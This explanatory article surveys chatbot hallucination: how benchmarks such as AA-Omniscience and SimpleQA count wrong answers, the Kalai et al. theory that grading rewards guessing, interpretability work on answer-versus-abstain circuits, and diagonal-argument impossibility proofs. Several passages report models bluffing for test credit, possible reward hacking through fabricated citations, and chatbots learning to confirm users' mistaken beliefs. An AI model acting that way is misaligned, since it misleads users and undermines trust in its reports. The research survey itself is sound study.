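# Can chatbot hallucination be fixed, and how should chatbots be regulated if it cannot?

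## What counts as a hallucination, and how is it measured?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Current ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are statistical models of text whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Their answers are often correct, but some are fluent, specific and false, with nothing in the wording to show that they are false. Researchers and companies call this hallucination. For example, a chatbot may cite a court case that does not exist, or give the wrong birthday for a real person in the same tone it uses to state the boiling point of water.

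Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To produce an answer, the software picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer ends. Unless the developer has attached a search tool or a set of documents, the software never looks up facts. What the model has learned about the world is stored in its parameters as tendencies to continue a text one way rather than another. These tendencies make the continuation of "The capital of France is" nearly certain, but the software can produce an answer just as fluently when the continuation is very uncertain, as with "The title of my great-uncle's dissertation is".

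Developers set the parameters in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across a huge body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word more probable. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), that text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model is trained only on examples of fluent language. After pretraining, the model continues text well but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions. In post-training, developers turn it into a chatbot by training it on sample conversations and then rewarding the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. This stage also affects how readily the model abstains, meaning it declines to answer or replies that it does not know.

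### Hallucinations, lies and slips

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", and adds that the model produces them confidently. In its example, a widely used chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong, for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers behind the work. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday. Each answer was the right kind of thing (a title or a date), so a reader with no other source would have had little reason to doubt it.

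Hallucinating differs from lying because a liar believes one thing and says another in order to mislead, while the definition of hallucination requires neither belief nor intent. It is an empirical question whether a model's internal workings still show signs that an answer may be wrong. The answer bears on calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right.

Hallucinations are only one kind of error. If a chatbot drops a digit in a long sum, few people would say that it hallucinated. A wrong answer also does not count if the chatbot says it is unsure ("possibly 1962, but check"), because the reader has been warned. Some cases are less clear. A model that repeats a popular myth meets the definition because it confidently states a plausible falsehood, even though the mistake began with the people who wrote the training text. Tests mostly ignore these distinctions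 and count wrong answers.

A hallucination test can check a chatbot's answer against the source it was given or against the facts, and these checks measure different things. If a user pastes in a lease with a 30-day notice period and the chatbot's summary gives 60 days, the summary is false to the source. If the user pastes in a newspaper article that misdates a battle, a summary that repeats the wrong date is faithful to the article but factually wrong. A summary that silently corrects the date is factually right but unfaithful to the article. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly this distinction to set its test apart. It checks answers against authoritative publications on the subject, while some other tests look for contradictions with the model's input or its training data.

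### The quarrel over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, but a language model answering a factual question perceives nothing. Critics of the word often prefer "confabulation", the neurological term for when some patients with memory disorders fill a gap with an invented memory and believe it. The two behaviors are similar, since both involve filling gaps fluently with no intent to deceive. But "confabulation" implies that the speaker is unaware of the falsehood, and researchers are still investigating whether this is true of language models.

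"Bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is talk that is indifferent to truth. The term probably overstates the case, because post-training does reward correct answers to some degree. "Guess" is the plainest of the proposed names. It likens the model to an exam candidate who answers every question because a blank earns nothing, and it suggests a remedy, which is to change the marking. But it doesn't convey the model's confidence, since people who guess usually show that they are unsure. Some people distrust any new name because they suspect a gentler word would mainly serve to clean up a bad reputation. "Hallucination" remains in common use in both benchmarks and company documents, and the choice of label matters little as long as the definition is explicit.

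### Counting wrong answers

Published figures differ in how they count hallucinations. One example is AA-Omniscience, a test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025 and revised in October 2026. According to the firm's methodology, the revised version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, with subjects ranging from law and health to software engineering. Every question has one short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The model gets no documents and no search tool.

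In the test that Jackson and colleagues describe, the model is told to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A wrong answer can therefore reasonably be treated as a confident one. A second language model then sorts each reply into one of four classes. For a question about the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not at the right level of detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value without checking a source, the reply is classed as not attempted.

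Write c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not-attempted replies. The test reports three quantities:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer or answered only in part. It therefore measures the model's restraint when it lacks a correct answer, but not how often it lacks one. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero.

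On the December 2026 board of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of all questions answered wrongly, so the model answered 79 − 67 = 12% of questions wrongly. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model failed to get right. The model failed to get 21% right, so its rate is 12/21, or about 57%. The 12% and 57% figures describe the same answers, but they would give readers very different impressions of how often the model is wrong.

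Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on that board, 4%, at its medium reasoning setting. Its share of wrong answers among all questions must be below 4%, because the hallucination rate is a percentage of only the questions it failed to get right. At the high setting, Carbon has an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis's October article on the model (2026). Its wrong answers therefore make up 11% of the remaining 42%, or between 4% and 5% of all questions. The wrong-answer shares of two other models in the article can be calculated in a similar way.

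| Model and reasoning setting | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4–5% | 37–38% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% | 46 |

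Anyone choosing between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 by hallucination rate alone would pick Opus, which gives more wrong answers. Fable's rate is high partly because the rate is calculated only over the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Fable has few of these, but it gives a wrong answer to more than half of them instead of declining to answer.

### Which model to prefer

The choice between Fable and Carbon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses k points. Over 100 questions, Fable scores about 79 − 12k and Carbon, at the high setting, about 58 − 4.6k. These scores are equal when k is a little under 3, so Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than roughly three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and Carbon is better above that. When k reaches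 about 4, Carbon is overtaken by Argon, which answers only half the questions but gets nearly all of those right. These thresholds are rough because the published scores are rounded.

A writer collecting leads to check, or a programmer whose code will visibly fail if a function name is wrong, has a low k and should want the model that gets more right. Someone who will act on a drug dose without checking it has a high k. The relevant figure for that person is the share of the model's answers that are right, which, excluding partial answers, is about 87% for Fable, 93% for Carbon and 96% for Argon. But Carbon withholds a full answer on more than a third of the questions, which shifts the balance back towards Fable if the user has no other source. Abstention does little harm when the user can fall back on a search engine or a human expert. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that models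 with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates may suit systems that pass hard queries on to other tools.

The net score sets k at 1, which makes the penalty equal to the reward. That weighting is a choice, and Artificial Analysis uses a different one in its general Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and 100% minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. Fable leads Carbon by 13 on the net score, but the two are almost level under the index's weighting, each with a little over 10 of the 15 available points.

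### Three things to ask of a published rate

To interpret a hallucination rate in a news story or product announcement, a reader needs to know what questions the testers asked, what they divided the number of hallucinations by, and whether the model had sources to read.

Jackson and colleagues wanted AA-Omniscience to contain questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tested each one on leading models to keep the set difficult. Fable's 12% therefore does not estimate how often it misleads someone who asks about train travel or the French Revolution. In the October 2026 revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed "saturated" questions, which had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. Most models' scores fell as a result, though the models had not changed, and the firm warns against comparing scores across the two versions. An average over topics also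 hides differences between them. At the launch of the first version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first in law and xAI's Grok 4 first in health.

OpenAI and Artificial Analysis use different denominators to calculate hallucination rates. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. OpenAI defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions, which gives 26% and 75%. The AA-Omniscience formula divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, which would give 33% and 99%. As a share of the questions each model answered, the rates would be 54% and 76%. All three methods are valid, but rates calculated by different methods can't be meaningfully compared.

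Hallucination rates are sometimes reported with the wrong denominator. An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests*, reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and described the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The two figures can't both be shares of all questions, because they add up to more than 100%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions.

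A very low hallucination rate can also be misleading. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and Jackson and colleagues concede that its net score, also zero, would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They add that no real model came close to this, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. Still, on an earlier copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, and small models seldom top tests of knowledge. Grading errors also matter more when the rate is low. Argon's 2% is about 60 answers out of 3,000, and an automatic grader that wrongly failed one reply in a hundred could account for half of them.

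Finally, AA-Omniscience tests recall without sources. Many people use chatbots that search the web or read files they supply. These chatbots can find facts they could not recall, but they can also misreport a source that is correct. Tests that allow sources often use a different unit of scoring as well. Artificial Analysis runs a version of the legal company Harvey's benchmark in which the model drafts legal documents from a file of source material, and judges check each draft against that file. One material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero, even if the rest of the draft is sound.

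## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the most fully developed answer in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026; preprint September 2025). They prove that pretraining pushes a model towards some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. They also argue that post-training could remove many of these falsehoods, but that models keep guessing because the tests on which developers compete give more credit for guessing than for abstaining. The evidence for this argument about incentives is more mixed.

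### Judging statements and producing them

Language models repeat some of the many errors in their training text. Kalai and colleagues exclude this cause from their theorem by assuming that the text has no errors. A model trained on such text could avoid stating falsehoods by replying "I don't know" to everything, or by only reciting sentences from the text. But pretraining is meant to produce a model whose output resembles the whole range of what people write, including sentences that are not in the training text. The theorem applies to models that come close to that goal.

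The proof compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones, appearing as often as they do in real text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The test-taker has to sort the valid from the invalid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods in all, the model's verdict is "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|. Theorem 1 links the model's score on this test to the errors it makes when it writes:

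- err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, and err_iiv is the model's error rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration. A model generates falsehoods at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements, minus two corrections that are often small.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. A model that misjudges a falsehood as valid must give it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. Falsehoods make up half the test in equal shares, so each one accounts for only 1/(2|E|) of it. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the rate of generated errors as to the rate of misjudgements.

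Suppose the model wrongly classifies some true statements as invalid because it gives them too little probability. If these make up 10% of real text, they make up 5% of the test. A calibrated model will also produce low-probability statements about 10% of the time. Nearly all of these must be false, because true statements are far fewer than plausible falsehoods and each has a tiny probability.

For a question about someone's birthday, the correction |V|/|E| is only about half a percentage point, because there are two valid replies (the right date and an abstention) and 364 wrong dates. For yes-or-no questions the ratio is large, so Theorem 1 is of little use. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

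Researchers already know a good deal about why classifiers fail, and the theorem lets them apply that knowledge to text generation. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model rarely misjudges it or misspells words. Counting letters is harder, because models process text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter. In the preprint, OpenAI reported that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model can judge dates for that person no better than chance. Its err_iiv is then about one half, and the bound on its error rate is close to 100%.

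### The calibration term

The last term, δ, determines which models the theorem covers. It is the gap between how often the model produces statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and how often those statements appear in real text. Kalai and colleagues compare keeping δ small to requiring only that a weather forecaster's average forecast of rain match how often it rains. This is a weak requirement, since a model that knew nothing and gave every statement the same probability would meet it.

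Pretraining tends to make δ small because it pushes the probability of real text as high as possible. If the model produced its high-probability statements too rarely, raising all their probabilities by the same small factor would improve its score, and if it produced them too often, lowering them would. Once training has settled at a best score, neither change can improve it, so δ is near zero. Some direct evidence comes from GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for its answers closely matched how often they were right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

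A model can therefore escape the bound if it is miscalibrated in this sense. For example, a program that used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. One of the preprint's headings is "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been pretrained. The chatbots people use have all been post-trained, so the theorem sets no minimum for how often they hallucinate.

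In the theorem, "calibration" refers to how often the model produces certain kinds of text compared with how often people write them. A chatbot that says "I don't know" far more often than people do in its training text is miscalibrated in this sense. It may still be well calibrated in the everyday sense, meaning that it is right 80% of the time when it sounds 80% sure. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think developers must choose between accurate confidence and fewer falsehoods.

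### Facts that appear only once

Models see many birthdays in training, and few facts have less of a pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a pretrained model will err using the singleton rate, the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Their Theorem 3 states that the error rate on arbitrary facts is at least about the singleton rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is practically zero, and so is the lower bound on errors. Models rarely get capitals wrong.

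The full bound, which holds with 99% probability, has more terms:

- err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If δ is zero, the corrections lower the 20% guarantee to about 19% with a billion birthday statements and to about 8% with a million. The round figure of 20% is therefore reliable only for kinds of fact that appear in very large numbers.

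The link between the facts a model has seen once and its errors about facts it has never seen comes from an idea of Alan Turing's, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher's notebook lists 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species that appear only once. If you strike out one entry at random, the chance that its species appears nowhere else in the notebook is 20%. The next bird the birdwatcher sees is in much the same position as that entry, so the chance that it belongs to a new species is also about 20%.

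In the same way, a singleton rate of 20% means that about 20% of the next birthday statements people write will concern someone whose birthday is missing from the training text. A calibrated model produces statements about such people at roughly that rate, and since it has no information about the dates, it is wrong 364 times in 365. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the missing dates as if they were drawn at random after training, since training cannot depend on dates that never appeared in the text. The supplement also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate, so the lower bound on errors could not be much higher.

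This theorem extends an earlier one from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). Their example was posts about who ate what, where, when and why. If half of all such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model would make up about half of those it writes. The 2026 theorem adds questions and the option to abstain.

Kalai and Vempala also remark that once a model has begun a sentence that calls for a fact, it is unlikely to break off and say "I don't know", because sentences in the training text rarely do that. This helps to explain the confident tone. People who write down a birthday usually know it and state it without hedging, so a model that imitates them will use the same wording for a date that appeared often in its training text and for one it has made up.

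Controlled simulations have supported the prediction. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once. When they deliberately miscalibrated their models by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, the hallucination rate fell by half in some cases, as one would expect from the δ term. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), the theory also implies that one could estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate from simple counts of the training data. Outsiders can seldom make those counts for a commercial chatbot, because developers do not usually publish the training text.

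The assumptions are strong. Each question has a single right answer, which can be written in only one way and is drawn at random, independently of every other answer. Real facts are less arbitrary. A person's name, for example, hints at their nationality and decade of birth. *Innovation* (2026) shows how much the original 2023 bound depends on such conditions. One form of the bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it, and removing that limit requires a further assumption about how probability is spread over the unseen facts.

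The theorem also assumes that users' questions cover the same mix of topics as the training text. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and expect real error rates to be higher, though the rates could be lower for someone who asks only about famous people.

Invented books, articles and court cases, the best-known hallucinations, don't fit the singleton account well. Kalai and colleagues note that authors and publishers advertise their work, so a title usually appears on personal pages, in CVs, in catalogues and in other people's reference lists. The singleton rate for publications should therefore be low, yet models have often fabricated them. This doesn't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum. They suggest that a neural network stores titles poorly, and less reliably than a database filled from the same text. That is plausible, but they don't measure how much of the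 problem it explains.

### Why guessing pays

During post-training, developers could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of marking tests works against this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. A model with a probability p of being right scores an average of p points by answering and zero by abstaining, so answering is better whenever p is above zero, even if it is 1 in 365.

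If a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention still earns nothing, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the threshold t in the paper. L is the same as k in the comparison of Fable and Carbon above.

| Points lost for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Best choice for a model that is 60% sure |
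|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | Abstain |

The SimpleQA figures above show OpenAI's o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini on accuracy, even though o4-mini gives far more wrong answers and GPT-5-mini declines to answer more often. Kalai and colleagues got the same ordering in their own run, with GPT-5-mini right on 16.0% of the questions and wrong on 20.8%. They then added an instruction that only fully correct answers would earn credit, and GPT-5-mini began to answer nearly everything. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini had given 56 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and about six fewer correct ones, but a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy counts only the difference in correct answers.

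In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine marked each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and SWE-bench, a test of programming. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply such as an abstention might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some hallucinations might get 5 or 6.

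Some influential scores, such as Artificial Analysis's index, have since started to count wrong answers against a model. Kalai and colleagues say that developers choose their data, architectures and algorithms with an eye to benchmark scores, which is surely true, but they do not measure how much this affects hallucination. Programming tests, for example, check whether a model's change to the code works, and it is far from clear that practice at such tasks makes a model more likely to invent a birthday. Developers can also resist the pressure to raise their scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon withholds a full answer on about half of the AA-Omniscience questions.

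The closest thing to a direct test is a study of fabricated citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) put 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical research to twelve versions of openly available models, from base models to fully post-trained ones in the same families. On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 5% in the base models to 57% at the end of post-training. Base models seldom cite anything, so part of that rise comes from models citing more often. Asking for at least two citations raised the share for post-trained models from 34% to 74% across all the questions. Asking only for a longer answer had a much smaller effect.

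These results fit the incentive account, since a made-up reference looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't check. But two other findings fit it less well. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure works, where bluffing should increase reward the most, and it did not. Most of the rise also happened by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates sample answers, before the stages that reward preferred answers. The models may simply have learned to include citations and do as the user asks. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause, and that proof would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

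### What happens inside a model

Both halves of the theory treat the model as a black box, but other researchers have looked at the internal signals that go with answering and abstaining. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many signals, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Some signals were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, and the same signals showed this pattern across all four categories.

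Ferrando and colleagues artificially turned up the signals to test whether they affect behaviour. When they turned up the "unknown" signal, the smallest Gemma model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it even refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they turned up the "known" signal, it invented details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer questions about. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The researchers had found the signals in the base model, but the same signals controlled refusals in the chat version. So pretraining seems to give a model some ability to detect whether it has information about a subject, and post-training puts that ability to use.

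Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model declines to answer by default, and signals for a familiar name switch this default off. This suggests that a hallucination can start when a name, such as that of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model lacks the fact the user wants.

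In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked why a model answers even when it shows signs that a question has no answer. They tested ten models from five families on questions with and without answers. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. Just before the first word of each reply, they compared the model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. The difference, which they call the margin, matched whether the model then answered or abstained 98% of the time.

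Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible. They attached an adjustable dial to every component and set the dials to separate the two kinds of question as well as possible. Then they applied pressure to turn all the dials up, and separately to turn them all down. Most dials moved, but those on a median of 5% of the components resisted. These components fell into two groups, one promoting answering and one promoting abstaining.

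The components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining tend to act later, often too weakly to reverse the earlier effect. Strengthening the answering components enough almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but strengthening the abstaining components only reduced mistaken answers, even at a thousand times the normal strength. A small program that read the signals of these components and decided whether to answer was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins. The models therefore contained the information needed for a better decision but used it poorly.

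The evidence has limits. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components labelled as promoting answering, the models answered more unanswerable questions, so the labels are only a rough guide to what the components do. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a person's birthday. And it only partly supports the idea that models are always in exam mode. Before any intervention, the margins favoured answering on 30% of the unanswerable questions in the test set, but favoured abstaining on 32% of the answerable ones. A model that had learned to always guess would not abstain so often on answerable questions. These models are much smaller than the leading chatbots, and their errors seem to come more from difficulty telling the two kinds of question apart than from a bias towards answering.

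*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025), a rebuttal of the preprint, argues that changing incentives cannot cure hallucination. Ackermann and Emanuilov contend that a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, models only how words go together, has to produce some continuation, and has no internal means of detecting when it lacks the facts. Their evidence is an external checker that compares each claim with a structured database and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

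An external checker may well work, but that wouldn't rule out a mechanism inside the model that could do part of the same job. The experiments on Gemma are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model has no internal means of withholding an answer. "I don't know" is a continuation, and researchers can make a model more or less likely to produce it by adjusting a single signal. Ackermann and Emanuilov are more convincing when they say that such signals reflect patterns in text and involve no contact with the world. The Karpathy example suggests that familiarity with a name is an unreliable sign of knowing the fact.

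### Causes outside the theory

Kalai and colleagues do not claim to explain every hallucination. They list other sources of error, including falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike anything in that text, and problems that no computer could solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking a good cipher. Their scheme also classifies responses only as correct, wrong or abstentions, so it treats a biography with one wrong date the same as a wholly invented one and has no category for hedged answers.

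The theory does not cover the influence of human raters. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives this as a separate explanation of hallucination: the raters whose preferences guide post-training prefer replies that agree with them. A chatbot could learn from this to confirm a user's mistaken belief, whatever the benchmarks reward. Better scoring of abstentions on factual tests would do little to prevent that.

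Kalai, Nachum and Zhang worked at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint, as the *Nature* paper discloses. Their co-author Vempala, of Georgia Tech, declared no competing interests. The OpenAI affiliation matters little for the theorems, because anyone can check the proofs, but it matters more for the framing. The paper presents hallucination as a by-product of training objectives and scoring "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency", and mainly proposes that benchmark questions state the penalty for a wrong answer. In a trial, stating a higher penalty generally made four leading models abstain more.

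That framing shifts some of the responsibility from the companies that build chatbots to the people who write tests. Yet the companies decide what to reward in post-training and which scores to advertise, and nothing in the theory prevents them from penalising wrong answers even if the tests do not. The claim that hallucination is not inherent also conflicts with separate proofs from the theory of computation, which conclude that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs.

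## Do the impossibility proofs show that hallucination cannot be removed?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) contains the best known of these proofs. It concludes that no choice of design, training data or prompts can eliminate hallucination from a language model. The mathematics is sound, but it proves less than the title suggests, because it counts any departure from a single correct reply as a hallucination and does not show how often users would encounter one.

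### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues ignore a model's inner workings and treat it as a computable function, meaning a program that takes any string of text, always finishes, and returns another string. They also treat the truth as a computable function, f, where f(s) is "the only correct output" for every input s. Some program could therefore answer every question in this imaginary world. Training uses only correct examples and can last for any finite time. Real models have worse data and less time, so the proof doesn't depend on poor training.

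Suppose a program can list every model in some family. One such family contains all programs whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input (polynomial time). According to Xu and colleagues, this family includes every existing language model. A model changes as it trains, so each stage of its training gets its own place in the list. Now list all possible inputs, and write every model's answer to every input in a table. In this small example, the answers are single digits.

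| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **7** | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 7 | **4** | 5 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 3 | 4 | **5** | 9 |
| Model 4 | 7 | 2 | 6 | **1** |
| Truth | 8 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The last row is built from the diagonal, in bold. The correct answer to question 1 is model 1's answer plus one, the correct answer to question 2 is model 2's answer plus one, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one question. Model 4, for example, gets question 3 right but question 4 wrong. The same is true of any larger or better-trained model from the same family, because it is already in the list. With text instead of digits, the correct answer can be the next string in some fixed ordering of all strings. Georg Cantor used the same kind of argument in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

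A small change to the proof gives each model infinitely many errors instead of one. If the correct answer to each question n differs from the answers of all the first n models, then model 3, for example, is wrong on question 3 and every question after it.

No program can list all computable models, because no program can check in general whether another one always finishes. Xu and colleagues therefore handle the general case one model at a time. The training stages of a single model form a list, so the same construction yields a truth that this model never learns, but that truth depends on the model. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that a single truth exists that no computable model gets entirely right. No program can compute that truth, since such a program would itself be a model that got everything right.

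A model therefore cannot eliminate its own errors by reflecting on its answers, because the model and its reflection together are also a computable function. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends this argument to using a second model to correct the first.

Some real questions have a right answer that contradicts whatever the model says. For example, a chatbot that must answer yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be no?" will be wrong either way. If it says yes, it has wrongly predicted a no, and if it says no, it has denied giving the answer it just gave. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. More generally, f is computable in the proof of Xu and colleagues, so someone could write a program that computes it and ask the model what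 the program will print. That is a real question with a right answer, which gives some support to their claim that the imaginary world is part of the real one and that their result therefore applies there too.

### What the proof counts as a hallucination

The formal definition is short. Write h^[i] for the model h after i training examples:

- h hallucinates with respect to f if, for every training stage i, there is an input s such that h^[i](s) ≠ f(s).

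The proof requires only one wrong reply at each stage, and that reply need not be plausible or confident. Because f allows only one string, any other reply counts as wrong, including a blank, gibberish, or a correct answer in different words. "I don't know" also counts as wrong unless it is the string f allows.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu, a different Xu, accepts the theorems but finds these definitions too restrictive. The paper's reasons are that a fact can be stated in many ways and that "I don't know" is not simply a wrong answer. Bowen Xu also points out that real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so the number of possible inputs is finite and a large enough training set could in theory contain the right answer to every one. This is correct but of little practical use, because even with only 26 letters and a space,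 there are 27^50 possible strings of 50 characters, a number with 72 digits.

Shi and colleagues do not assume a single right answer. In their proof, every reply to the critical question is correct except the one the model is most likely to give. The theorem still holds, but the guaranteed error becomes very small. If there are a million possible replies, the most likely one must have a probability of at least one in a million, so the proof guarantees an error rate of only one in a million on that question.

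Xu and colleagues remark that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, which is sensible but doesn't fit their formal definition. They add that once a model answers any question outside its training data, the diagonal argument applies to that answer, so the model hallucinates in some formal world. This is a weak sense of hallucinating. For any guess a person or program makes about something unseen, one can describe a world in which the guess is wrong, even if it is right in the actual world.

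The proof also leaves out the errors that most people complain about. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities, which would include most questions about birthdays and court citations. In contrast, one of their examples of a task that today's models must fail is listing every string of n characters in a two-letter alphabet, which takes at least 2^n steps. For n = 50 the list has about a quadrillion entries, and a well-designed chatbot would reply that it is too long to write out.

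Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a similar criticism in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*. Kambhampati thought the proof appeared accurate but was too broad to explain why particular hallucinations happen, and noted that models also hallucinate on simple requests.

### Problems that no program can solve

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and from undecidable problems, which no program can solve in every case. The standard example is the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will stop or run forever.

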